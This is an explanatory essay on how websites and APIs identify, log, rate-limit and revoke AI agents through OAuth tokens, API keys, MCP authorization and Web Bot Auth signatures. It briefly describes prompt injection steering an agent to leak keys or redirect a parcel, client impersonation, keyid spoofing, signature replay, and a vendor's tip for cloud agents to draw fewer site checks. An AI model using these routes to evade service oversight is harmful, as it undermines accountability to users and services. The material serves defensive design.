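# What Online Services Can See and Control When AI Agents Act Through Screens or APIs

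## What a service sees when an agent acts

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the last. Most tasks that people give agents, such as booking a train or changing an order, involve a website, app or platform run by another company, called the service. An agent can use a service in two ways. An API agent sends structured requests to an application programming interface (API), the part of a service that accepts instructions from software. A screen agent uses the interface that the service built for people, reading pages or screenshots and then clicking, scrolling and typing.

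An agent can involve up to three parties: the user who sets the task, the agent operator that runs the agent, and the developer that trained its model. One company can be both operator and developer, as OpenAI is with the agent in ChatGPT. The service receives requests from the agent rather than dealing directly with any of these parties. The contents of those requests largely determine what the service can learn about the agent and how it can respond.

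A service cannot always choose whether an agent acts through its API or through the screen. An API agent can work only where the service has published a suitable API and issued a credential for it. A screen agent does not need the service to do either. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical essay on browsers with built-in AI agents, points out that such a browser can work on a site that offers no API and has given no permission, because it can use the ordinary web page instead.

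### Requests, logins and credentials

A web request is a message in which a program, usually a browser, asks a server to send or change something. It comes from an IP address, the number the network uses to deliver the reply. The address roughly indicates where the request came from, such as a home connection or a data centre. Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a widely used web server, warns that the address can be misleading because a proxy (a machine that passes on other machines' traffic) replaces the sender's address with its own.

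*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the standard for web requests, defines HTTP as stateless, which means that nothing in the basic protocol links one request to the next. With the protocol alone, a server that had just checked a customer's password could not link the next click to the same customer. Session cookies provide that link. Mozilla's *Using HTTP cookies* explains that after the customer submits a username and password, the server checks them and replies with a cookie that contains a session ID. The browser returns the cookie with later requests, and the server looks up the ID and sends the customer's own version of the page. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), a standard for cookies, gives 31d4d96e407aad42 as an example ID. The login session lasts as long as the server accepts the ID.

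After login, the service recognises a string of characters, the session ID, and no longer checks for a person. Mozilla warns that a thief who copies a session ID can appear to be logged in as its owner. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's rules on digital identity, describes a session as a link between the service and the software that the customer runs. An agent working inside that software can use the existing link. *Session Management* also requires customers to log in again periodically to confirm that they are still present.

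Most requests also carry a user-agent string, the text in which a browser or program names itself. Mozilla's *User-Agent* gives examples such as "curl/7.64.1", from a tool that programmers use to send requests, and a longer string from Google's crawler. The sender can put anything in this text. Even Chrome's string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari" as well as "Chrome", because websites have long searched the string for familiar names and withheld features from browsers whose strings lacked them. Educated Guesswork adds that two smaller browsers, Vivaldi and Brave, often send Chrome's string or something close to it. A string that contains "Chrome" is therefore weak evidence of which browser sent it, and no evidence of whether a person or an agent was operating that browser.

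Software that uses an API presents its own credential. An API key is a secret string that identifies the software or account making the request. An OAuth token lets a named application act for a user, within stated limits called scopes, without the user's password. NIST forbids services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present, since a token can stay valid long after the user has left.

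A server log is a file in which a service's computers write a line for each request they process. Apache's standard format records the IP address, the username if there is one, the time, the request, a code for success or failure, and the size of the reply. A longer version adds the page the visitor came from and the user-agent string. Whoever runs the server can change the format.

### One address change, two log entries

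Suppose that a customer, Dana, has ordered a lamp and asks an agent to redirect the parcel from home to the office.

On the API path, the agent's software sends one request with the order number and the new address, and attaches an OAuth token that Dana approved earlier. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, offers a real call of this sort. It changes the shipping address on an order, and it works only for an app that holds a permission such as `write_orders`. (Shopify's call is for apps that work for the shop and not for the shopper, but the mechanism is the same.)

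On the screen path, the agent opens Dana's order page, finds and clicks the button for changing the address, types into the form and submits it. The browser attaches Dana's session cookie to each request. The lamp goes to the office, as it does on the API path.

The service's log might then contain one of the two illustrative entries below. They loosely follow Apache's format, with added fields for the application and the credential, and the browser's user-agent string is shortened.

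```
API call
198.51.100.24  user=dana  app=ErrandPal  token=t-7f3a  scope=write_orders
[05/Dec/2026:10:14:07]  "POST /api/orders/1182/address"  200
"ErrandPal/2.1"

Browser session
203.0.113.77  user=dana  app=-  session=s-c41e
[05/Dec/2026:10:14:07]  "POST /orders/1182/address"  200
"Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh) Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36"
```

The IP address in the API entry belongs to a server that ErrandPal's operator rents, which is consistent with the rest of the entry. The address in the browser entry belongs to Dana's home connection, which Dana has always used for shopping, so it gives the service no reason for suspicion.

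Both entries carry `user=dana`, so the service can conclude that the sender held a valid credential for Dana's account, but not that Dana was there.

The application field distinguishes the two entries. The service has ErrandPal on file because the operator registered the application before the service issued any tokens for it. The service can look up the operator and search the log for everything else ErrandPal did that day, for Dana or anyone else. In the browser entry, the field holds a hyphen, which Apache uses for missing information. The service had no application to record because the request came from a browser returning a cookie the service had given it.

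Token `t-7f3a` covers only orders, so ErrandPal cannot use it to change Dana's password, and the service can cancel it while Dana goes on shopping. Session `s-c41e` gives access to everything Dana can open after logging in. If the agent works in Dana's own browser, Dana's clicks carry the same session ID, and ending the session logs out both of them.

The time, request and status code in each entry show that a request to change the address on order 1182 succeeded at 10:14 (200 is a code for success). Either entry is enough to find out what happened to the parcel.

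The user-agent string is only the sender's description of itself, though "ErrandPal/2.1" agrees with the token here. The Chrome string correctly identifies the browser the agent used, but not the agent.

The API entry is also incomplete, because it identifies an application but not whether an AI model, a fixed script or Dana pressing a button decided to change the address. Some services record more. *Audit log events for agents*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes entries with a field named `actor_is_agent`, an ID for the agent's session and the name of the person who started it. Business customers find these entries by filtering for Copilot, GitHub's own agent, which GitHub can easily recognise because it runs Copilot itself. For outside software, GitHub has log fields for the token's ID, the token's scopes and the OAuth application's ID.

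Other services record fewer details, or have only recently begun to record them. This matters because a credential helps with oversight only if the service records whose it was. Shopify's *Basic Event* describes a record with the title of the app that made a change and separate yes-or-no fields for whether an app or an administrator caused it. Ashby (2026), which makes recruiting software, announced in August that its audit log would attribute actions taken with an API key to an "ApiUser", some of which it had previously filed under "Other".

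### Where the agent's browser runs

The browser entry depends considerably on where a screen agent's browser runs. A local agent controls a browser on the user's device, while a cloud agent controls one on the operator's servers. In both cases, the AI model itself runs on a company's servers in the great majority of products.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes a local agent, a browser extension that can read a page and then click, type or fill in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. An Educated Guesswork essay explains that software in the browser sends the page's contents to the model, which sends back an instruction, such as to click a certain button, and the browser carries it out. The request to the service therefore leaves from the user's device, over the user's connection, and the browser attaches the cookie it already holds. The operator's servers never contact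 the service, and the model need never receive the cookie. An agent with this access is, in the essay's words, "basically the user". A local agent built to start with an empty browser profile has no existing login to use, although its requests still come from the user's address.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven agents, five local and two cloud-based, on a website that recorded the technical traits of each visiting browser. On a MacBook, four of the five local agents reported the laptop's own screen size of 1440 by 900 pixels. Only Skyvern, an open-source agent, substituted a different screen and time zone. The two cloud agents reported other computers. Manus, an agent from Meta, nearly always appeared as a small Linux machine with its clock on universal time, and ChatGPT Agent appeared as a computer with 13 processor cores and a single font. Wang and colleagues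 also note that many agents send a generic user-agent string and that local ones often use home internet connections, so those two signals do not distinguish such agents from people.

A cloud agent starts without the user's logins or browsing data. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and logins and does not access the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sessions on the user's device. Before such an agent could change the order, Dana would have to log in to the shop inside the cloud browser. The shop would then issue a second cookie, which might stay valid after Dana shut the laptop. The shop would now have two sessions for one account, and could in principle end the agent's and leave Dana's alone, if it could tell which was which.

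A service can sometimes identify an agent by its IP address. Opulent, a vendor of agent software, tells customers that some sites recognise the data-centre addresses of its cloud browser and respond with extra checks, a fresh login or a block. It recommends using its local browser to avoid this, including for banking. One vendor's manual is weak evidence of how many sites do this, but it suggests that agent operators know which kind of agent attracts less attention.

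Some products mix the two arrangements. Browser Use, which makes an open-source agent and rents out cloud browsers, offers a "profile sync" that copies the user's cookies from a local browser to a cloud one. The service then receives the user's existing session ID from a new machine. Anthropic's Cowork runs the agent's session in the cloud but its browser in an app on the user's desktop, so the requests should come from the user's own connection.

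### Four questions for each path

A service can control agents in many ways, from credentials and rate limits to lawsuits. The example of Dana's parcel suggests four questions for judging each one, whether the agent acts through a screen or an API.

1. Can the service tell that an agent acted? If it cannot, any rule that it makes for agents depends on their operators' goodwill.
2. Can it tell whose agent it was? The user, the operator and the developer may be three different parties. The browser entry above identifies only the user, who may know the least about why the agent did what it did.
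3. Can it slow the agent down? A rate limit, meaning a cap on requests in a given time, has to count against something, such as a key, an account or an address. If the only thing to count against is Dana's account, the limit slows Dana as well.
4. Can it stop the agent alone? The service may want to cut off ErrandPal for every customer, or only for Dana, and in neither case does it want to lock Dana out.

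The answers can differ within a single errand, because an agent can take both paths. ErrandPal might use a token from the calendar company to check Dana's calendar through an API and find a day when Dana will be at the office. It might then change the delivery address through the web pages of a shop that has no API for customers. The calendar company's log would contain an entry like the first one above, and the shop's log would contain one like the second. If the calendar company cancelled the token, ErrandPal could still change orders at the shop.

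## How API credentials tie actions to a named agent

The shop in Dana's case could record ErrandPal's name because of an exchange that took place before the address change. Such exchanges usually follow OAuth, a protocol maintained by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

OAuth involves three pieces of software. The client is the application requesting access, here ErrandPal. The authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens, which the API accepts. The shop may run the authorization server itself or have another company run it.

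### From registration to the audit record

ErrandPal's operator first registers the application with the shop. Traditionally, the operator fills in a form with the application's name, a redirect address to which the authorization server will later send users back, and anything else the shop requires, such as a contact person or proof that the company exists. The shop replies with a client ID and often a secret. It can rely on the application's name only as far as it has checked it.

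Agents often need to use services whose owners have never heard of them, and filling out a registration form at every service is impractical. The problem is common in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface through which AI applications reach tools and data run by others. For such cases, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that the operator publish a short file on its own website, containing the application's name and redirect addresses, and use the file's web address as the client ID. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the ID inside matches the address exactly. This ties ErrandPal's name to a domain it controls. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, contrast this with dynamic registration, an older method in which the software sends its own details on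 the spot and the service has to trust them. A service can accept these files from any domain or only from domains it already trusts.

To get Dana's consent, ErrandPal then sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with ErrandPal's client ID and the scopes it is requesting. Dana logs in there, so ErrandPal never handles the password. Dana then sees a page with ErrandPal's name and the permissions it has requested. If Dana approves, the shop has a record that someone who could log in as Dana allowed ErrandPal to change orders.

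The shop has learned nothing about the lamp. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, engineers at six companies including Amazon and OpenAI, call the user's task the agent's "mission" but do not specify how to translate it into permissions. They recommend that users log in with a passkey or another phishing-resistant method. Passkeys usually require a fingerprint or a PIN, so a screen agent in Dana's browser would also find it harder to complete the consent process alone.

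Some agents ask the user to confirm a step in the agent's own window, for example "Change the address on order 1182?" The shop does not see the user click to confirm. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say the click counts as authorization only if the authorization server then issues a matching grant, perhaps after sending a prompt to Dana's phone. They concede that the existing protocol for such prompts is poorly suited to confirmations in the middle of a task.

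After Dana approves, the authorization server sends a one-time code through the browser to the redirect address, and ErrandPal's software exchanges the code for an access token. The flow in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) includes a check that the same software started and finished it. The software generates a random secret, sends a scrambled version with the first request, and sends the secret itself with the last. An application with its own cryptographic key can also prove its identity at this point. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets ErrandPal get more access tokens while Dana is away.

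ErrandPal then attaches the access token to each API call. The API checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, that the authorization server issued it for this API, and that its scopes cover the request. If ErrandPal had only the `read_orders` scope and tried to change the address, an API that follows the MCP rules would reject the request and name the missing scope. ErrandPal could then ask Dana for that scope by sending her back to the consent page.

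Scopes restrict kinds of action. The scope `write_orders`, for example, covers every order in the account and doesn't prevent a change to the wrong address. Each service defines its own scopes and can make them too broad to be of much use. Kasselman and colleagues observe that access tokens typically allow more than any single transaction needs. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, a list of the OAuth working group's documents, includes a 2023 standard called Rich Authorization Requests. It lets an application ask for something as narrow as one payment of a stated amount, but the service has to build support for it.

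The last step is the audit record. Kasselman and colleagues require a service to log at least the following:

- the agent's identifier, and the user's if there is one
- the resource, the requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time, and an ID that links related requests
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

They also want tampering with the log to be detectable. They recommend recording each token's ID or hash (a short code computed from the token) instead of the full token, because anyone who found a full token in a log might be able to use it. The list doesn't include the AI model or its developer, so a service could record everything on it and still not know whose model chose the action.

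In practice, a service's logs can leave out the agent. *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026), an article from the login software vendor WorkOS, describes logs that contain only the user's name, although a token often includes a client ID that the service could also record.

### Impersonation and delegation

A token can present the agent as the user or identify the two separately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693, a standard from 2020) calls the first impersonation and the second delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies the user, and within the limits of that token the API cannot distinguish the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the API can read from the token that the agent is acting for the user.

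To get a delegation token, ErrandPal's software sends the authorization server two tokens, one that represents Dana and one that represents the agent. The server checks both and returns the delegation token. If the software sends only Dana's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token.

Many such tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are signed pieces of text made up of labelled values called claims. An illustrative delegation token for Dana's errand might look like this once decoded:

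```
{
  "iss": "lampshop-login",
  "aud": "lampshop-orders",
  "exp": 1796466600,
  "scope": "write_orders",
  "sub": "dana",
  "client_id": "errandpal",
  "act": {
    "sub": "errandpal-agent-7"
  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the subject, Dana, whose account the agent is using. The `client_id` identifies the application that the operator registered, and the `act` claim identifies the actor, a particular agent that ErrandPal runs. The other claims give the token's issuer, the API that should accept it, its expiry time (10:30 UTC on 5 December 2026, in seconds since 1970) and its scope. ErrandPal cannot change the actor's name without invalidating the signature. But the signature shows only who issued the token, so the name is only as reliable as the issuer's check on the agent.

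Without the `act` claim, this would be an impersonation token under the standard, although the shop could still identify ErrandPal from the `client_id`. Kasselman and colleagues use the `client_id` claim for the agent's identity. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, prefers to use the client ID for the registered application and the actor for whatever exercises the permission. Identifying the actor separately helps when an operator runs several agents under one registration. If agent 7 began sending parcels to the wrong city, the shop could search for that agent's other actions without suspecting every ErrandPal agent.

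Agents can also hand work to each other. Suppose agent 7 passes the errand to an agent at a courier company. The new token would name the courier's agent in the outer `act` claim and agent 7 in a second `act` claim nested inside it. Under the standard, services are to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims. Earlier actors are included only for information. Their names can help a later investigation, but a shop that follows the standard cannot turn away the courier's agent because the shop distrusts agent 7.

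Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving, extending or checking the chain as one token is exchanged for the next. They propose six variants, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part of it, because a courier company, for example, may not want every customer to know its suppliers.

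The examples in the 2020 standard are an administrator who acts for a user and a chain of backend systems that call one another, not AI agents. Under the standard, each authorization server decides whether to name an actor at all, so a service that wants the `act` claim for AI agents has to arrange for it with whoever issues the tokens.

### What an API key identifies

Using an API key skips most of these steps. Someone with an account at the service copies a key from a settings page and pastes it into a program. The program's user sees no consent page, and the key by itself does not identify them. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern for agent identity", a common practice that developers should avoid, because the keys carry no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

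The service knows which account it issued a key to, and sometimes that is enough to identify the agent. If ErrandPal's operator created a separate key for each agent, the shop could distinguish them about as well as it could with the token above. But the operator doesn't have to do this. A developer may give three agents the same key, and a sales team may share one integration, so that the service sees only the firm. An intermediary, such as a company that books hotels for other companies' agents, may use a single key for thousands of travellers. The hotel can ask the intermediary who was behind a booking, but whether it finds out depends on the intermediary's records and willingness to answer.

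OAuth reduces this problem but does not remove it. Scalekit, a vendor of login software, describes thousands of copies of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, sharing one client ID. This simplifies registration, but the ID identifies the product, not the copy. The service can still tell users apart by the token's subject claim. However, OAuth also lets an application request a token on its own behalf, and that token does not identify a user. An intermediary that uses such tokens gives the service little more information than an API key would.

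The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can add an intermediary between the agent and the shop. Dana's agent might send its request to an MCP server, which offers the shop's functions as a tool and calls the shop's API. MCP forbids the server to pass along the agent's token, because a token accepted at every stop could be stolen at one and used at the others. The shop therefore receives the MCP server's credential instead of the agent's. Unless the server obtained that credential through a token exchange that kept the agent's name, the shop's log will contain the MCP server's name instead.

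API keys are also common in this setting. IAMDevBox, a site about identity software, reports an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. These figures count published servers, many of which may have few users, so they do not measure the share of agents' actions that use a key. MCP's rules partly explain the result. Authorization is optional, and a server that runs on the user's machine and exchanges messages directly with the agent is supposed to take its credentials from the machine's settings, where developers commonly store keys.

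Keys are also easy to copy. An ordinary key or token is a bearer credential, meaning the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. People paste keys into code and shared documents, and Kasselman and colleagues warn that attackers can find tokens in log files and crash reports. AI agents can also leak keys through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. Those instructions could lead the model to reveal any key it can see. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the model access to credentials. The program around the model should attach them to requests after the model has chosen an action.

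If a thief uses ErrandPal's credential, the shop's log will contain ErrandPal's name. The entry is good evidence that someone used the credential, but weaker evidence that ErrandPal did. Since 2020, OAuth has had standards for tying a token to a private key so that a copied token is useless without the key, but developers have to implement them.

A program can even obtain a token in ErrandPal's name without stealing one. Carleton and Parecki describe how a malicious program can impersonate an application that runs on the user's own computer. The program gives ErrandPal's client ID, waits at the local address where ErrandPal would normally collect the one-time code, and takes the code when Dana approves. The authorization server fetches the correct file and Dana sees the correct name, so either is unlikely to detect the impersonation. Carleton and Parecki advise services to show an extra warning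 for applications that use only local addresses. For applications that run on a company's web servers, the IETF's *Client ID Metadata Document*, a set of slides from a working-group meeting, recommends a published key that the application can use to prove its identity.

### Standards, drafts and deployed systems in late 2026

The core of OAuth has been a standard since 2012 and Token Exchange since 2020, and services can use both for agents today. The rules written for AI agents are mostly Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. A working group may adopt a draft and develop it, but the IETF publishes it as a standard only after further review.

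The IETF's June 2026 list for the OAuth group contains 46 related drafts that the group had not adopted, at least ten of them with "agent" or "agentic" in the title. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that one participant at a meeting that month asked how the group should choose among them when there was "too much for one person to read". The group's new charter, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), dates from the same week and commits it to developing ways to authorize agents that work for users, including agents that operate across several organisations.

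An early proposal, Senarath's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), suggested a `requested_agent` field that an application would use to name the agent when asking for the user's consent. A later version of that draft, Thilina and Dissanayaka's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), expired in February 2026. By September 2026, WIMSE, an IETF group that works on identities for software, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a draft of its own.

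Kasselman and colleagues mostly combine existing standards. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists. It also gets a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. Before issuing the credential, the operator's systems can check what software is running and where. The identifier thus belongs to a running program, whereas a client ID may cover every copy of a product. An agent can prove it holds the key by signing its requests, and Web Bot Auth adapts this approach for websites.

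Two other drafts, both still individual proposals, would add more detail. McGuinness proposes a label for the type of actor, so that software could tell an AI agent from other kinds. The label would supply a fact missing from the API log entry for Dana's parcel, provided that the token's issuer applied it honestly. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often record isolated events, while an investigator needs to connect what the user intended with the permission the user gave and the action the agent took.

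MCP's authorization rules are further along because developers can already build on a published version, dated July 2026. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes that version's changes as refinements of established OAuth practice. MCP depends on OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of the protocol, and on a method for using a web address as a client ID, both of which were still IETF drafts in mid-2026. Token Exchange is not among the specifications MCP builds on. A service that follows MCP's standard flow can learn which application it is dealing with and which user approved it, but it is not guaranteed a separate name for the agent.

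Companies can also manage agents' access through a corporate directory, the central system employees use to log in to many services. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, a working-group draft by Parecki and others (2026), describes how an application can use an employee's existing company login to obtain a token from another service. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, lists a related extension to MCP called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The directory can also allow or block particular client IDs. The service may then rely on the employer's decision instead of asking for the employee's consent, so its records should show whether the employer or the employee approved the access.

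NIST is at an earlier stage and published a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST proposes to demonstrate identity methods for agents in a laboratory, using commercial products, and to turn the results into a practical guide. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk scheduled for November.

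NIST's proposed demonstration covers agents inside enterprises, where one organisation manages the employees, their accounts and much of the software. Dana's shop has a harder problem because it has no directory where it can look up a stranger's agent.

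## How an agent can prove its identity to a website

A shop that has never heard of ErrandPal's operator can judge the screen agent only by the web requests it sends. Operators of honest automated programs have long put a name in the user-agent string and published the IP addresses they use. Websites publish instructions for such programs in a file called robots.txt.

### User-agent strings, IP addresses and robots.txt

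Any program can send "ErrandPal/2.1" as its user-agent string. According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the string may have to name both the agent and a browser such as Chromium for pages to display properly.

An IP address is harder to fake, because the site's reply goes to that address. If the operator publishes a list of its agents' addresses, a site can check each visitor's address against it. But many operators rent their servers, so the addresses belong to a cloud company that may later assign them to someone else. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, takes specialist knowledge, and can cause trouble if a previous holder misused it. A published list also doesn't help identify a local agent, because its requests come from the user's home connection.

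Under the robots.txt convention, which dates from 1994, a site owner lists the names of crawlers (programs that fetch pages in bulk, such as for a search engine) and the pages each should not visit. The file doesn't prove who a crawler is, because each crawler chooses its own name. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that nothing technical stops a crawler from ignoring the file. The major search engines have consistently complied, but scrapers often have not. Practice is less clear for agents that work for a user. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found six whose makers state that their crawlers respect robots.txt. For 16, they found no clear statement about robots.txt, access methods or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs.

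### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature to each request so a site can check the sender's name. Cloudflare, whose content delivery network passes traffic between websites and their visitors, proposed it in May 2025. Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026) says companies were using it well before 1 September 2026, when an IETF working group adopted the draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. The details may still change. According to the IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the group, Web Bot Auth can also protect operators from impostors who damage their reputation.

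Suppose ErrandPal runs a cloud agent, and Dana has logged in to the lamp shop inside the agent's browser. ErrandPal's operator has already generated a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to anyone. Software with the private key can compute a signature for a piece of text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. The public key does not help anyone make new signatures.

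The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on its own domain:

`https://errandpal.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`

A site that knows only the domain can therefore find the key. The encrypted connection shows that the file came from that domain. The operator can also point sites to another key file, or to the client ID file it may already have published to register for OAuth.

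When the agent submits Dana's new address, its software signs parts of the request and adds three headers (labelled lines at the top of the request). The example below follows the draft's format, with shortened codes. The notes after each `#` are not part of the request.

```
POST /orders/1182/address HTTP/1.1      # the action and the page
Host: lampshop.example                  # the site
Cookie: session=s-88b2                  # Dana's login in the cloud browser
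Signature-Agent: sig="https://errandpal.example"  # where the key is
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig")        # the parts that the signature covers
    ;created=1796465647                 # 10:14:07 UTC, 5 December 2026
    ;expires=1796465707                 # one minute later
    ;keyid="mT4c...9sA"                 # which public key to use
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"                 # what the signature is for
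Signature: sig=:k3Vw...Q==:             # the signature itself

address=14+Market+Street                # the new address
```

The signature here covers the method (POST), the site's domain (which the draft calls the authority), the page's path, the Signature-Agent header and the four parameters below them. The `keyid` is a hash of the public key, so the operator cannot choose it freely. The `tag` prevents anyone from reusing a signature made for another purpose.

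The shop, or a content delivery network working for it, then checks the request:

1. It reads the three headers and confirms that the tag is correct and that the signature has not expired.
2. It looks for a key with this `keyid` among those it has already fetched from errandpal.example. If it has none, it fetches the directory.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature.

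If the signature is valid, the shop can log the directory's address and allow, slow or block requests under that identity, much as it does with IP addresses. If the directory is unreachable and the shop has no stored key, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified rather than invalid, so that a fault on ErrandPal's server does not make its agents look like impostors. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests have none.

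The shop has to look up stored keys by both domain and `keyid`. If it used `keyid` alone, an attacker could publish a key at attacker.example, get the shop to fetch it, and then sign a request that names errandpal.example. The shop would find the attacker's key, verify the signature, and attribute the request to ErrandPal. The shop would never have contacted ErrandPal's directory, so ErrandPal could not detect this.

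The IETF's minutes of a November 2025 meeting record a related worry that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address. But copying the key does not let them sign with it, and they cannot relabel ErrandPal's requests as their own because each signature must cover the Signature-Agent header. Others at the meeting wanted the group to define the problem before choosing a solution. One of them, Brian Campbell, suggested mutual TLS as a less demanding method, in which the client presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. Meunier and Major instead put the signature in the request itself, so a proxy can pass it on with the request.

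### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Anyone who gets a copy of a signed request can send its signature again, which is called a replay. The signature in the example is useless at other shops because it covers lampshop.example, and at lampshop.example it works only for POST requests to one page. ErrandPal could have signed just the domain and the Signature-Agent header, the minimum that the draft allows. A copied signature would then be valid for any request to the shop, from any IP address. A scraper could attach it to its own requests and get whatever access the shop gives ErrandPal.

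Even the fuller signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the new delivery address. Someone with a copy of the whole request, including Dana's cookie, could change the address and send the request again. To prevent this, ErrandPal would have to add a Content-Digest header, which contains a hash of the body, and sign that as well. Meunier and Major leave this optional, partly because most automated requests only fetch pages, but it seems well worth doing for an agent that changes orders or spends money.

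The expiry time limits how long a copied signature remains useful. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check for reused signatures. A site could check by requiring a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, but all the servers that handle requests to the site would then need to share a record of recent nonces. Very short lifetimes cause failures when the agent's and site's clocks disagree.

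A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests. The draft has no revocation mechanism. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but a site that has stored a copy of the directory will keep accepting the key until it refreshes that copy. The draft's sample directory allows sites to keep their copies for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key for errandpal.example signed the covered parts of the request. This gives the shop much of what was missing from the browser entry in its log. The shop can link the request to Dana's account through the cookie and to ErrandPal through the signature. Since Dana's own browser does not sign its requests, the shop can also tell which of the account's two sessions the agent is using.

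The domain may not belong to the company the shop has in mind, since someone else could register errand-pal.example and sign every request correctly. An operator with a bad record can also move to a new domain. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent either, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

The signer may not be the agent's operator, because many operators rent cloud browsers from another company, the browser host, which signs the requests. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, signs with a key that belongs to the service, although Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. A shop that blocked the service's signature because of one bad agent could block many unrelated ones. The draft allows a request to carry two signatures, one from the agent and one from the remote browser. The browser's signature can show that it forwarded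 a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorized it to act, because the draft does not cover delegation.

The signature also does not identify the user. This is partly deliberate, because sites could use a key tied to one person to track that person across the web. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people behind them. This matters most for someone who runs an agent from a personal domain, because the agent's signature would identify its owner at every site it visited. The working group is also considering a way for bots to authenticate anonymously, and the IETF scheduled as much time for that proposal as for the signing draft on its July 2026 agenda.

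A site without a login may see thousands of ErrandPal's users behind one signature. Cloudflare's answer is a Hashed User ID. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), this ID lets a site act against one abusive user without shutting out everyone else who uses the same agent. In November, Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the matter to standards bodies, but did not name its members.

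The signature also does not show which AI model chose the action, or whether a model was involved at all. An ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

Finally, a signature doesn't show that Dana wanted the address changed. If a prompt injection made the agent redirect the parcel, ErrandPal's software would sign that request like any other. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares knowing an agent's identity to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

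### Why local agents are harder to sign for

A cloud agent's private key can stay on servers that the operator or browser host controls, so users never handle it. A local agent sends its requests from the user's device and needs access to the signing key when it does. If ErrandPal included one key in a browser extension, anyone who installed the extension could extract the key and sign as ErrandPal. Hiding the key in the code would only slow them down. After a leak, the operator would have to remove the key from its directory, and legitimate copies of the extension would fail the check until they received a new key.

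ErrandPal could give each installation its own key, so that extracting one would compromise only that copy. But the directory might then have to list millions of keys, and Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the size of the directories they accept. Each key would also let sites track its user.

Alternatively, ErrandPal's server could sign each request for the extension. This would keep the key safe, but the operator would see which sites the agent visited, and every request would wait for the server. As with OAuth, the server would also need to verify that it was signing for a genuine copy of the extension, not an impostor on the user's computer.

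When a local agent shares Dana's browser, its software must also sign the agent's requests and leave Dana's unsigned. If it signed both, the shop would record Dana's clicks as ErrandPal's.

One way round these problems is to run the agent locally but its browser remotely. The payments company Block designed its open-source agent Goose to run on the user's machine, yet Goose was among the first agents that Cloudflare recognised as signed. In Cloudflare's announcement, *The age of agents*, Lee explains that customers use these agents' remote browsers, so the signing key was presumably on a server.

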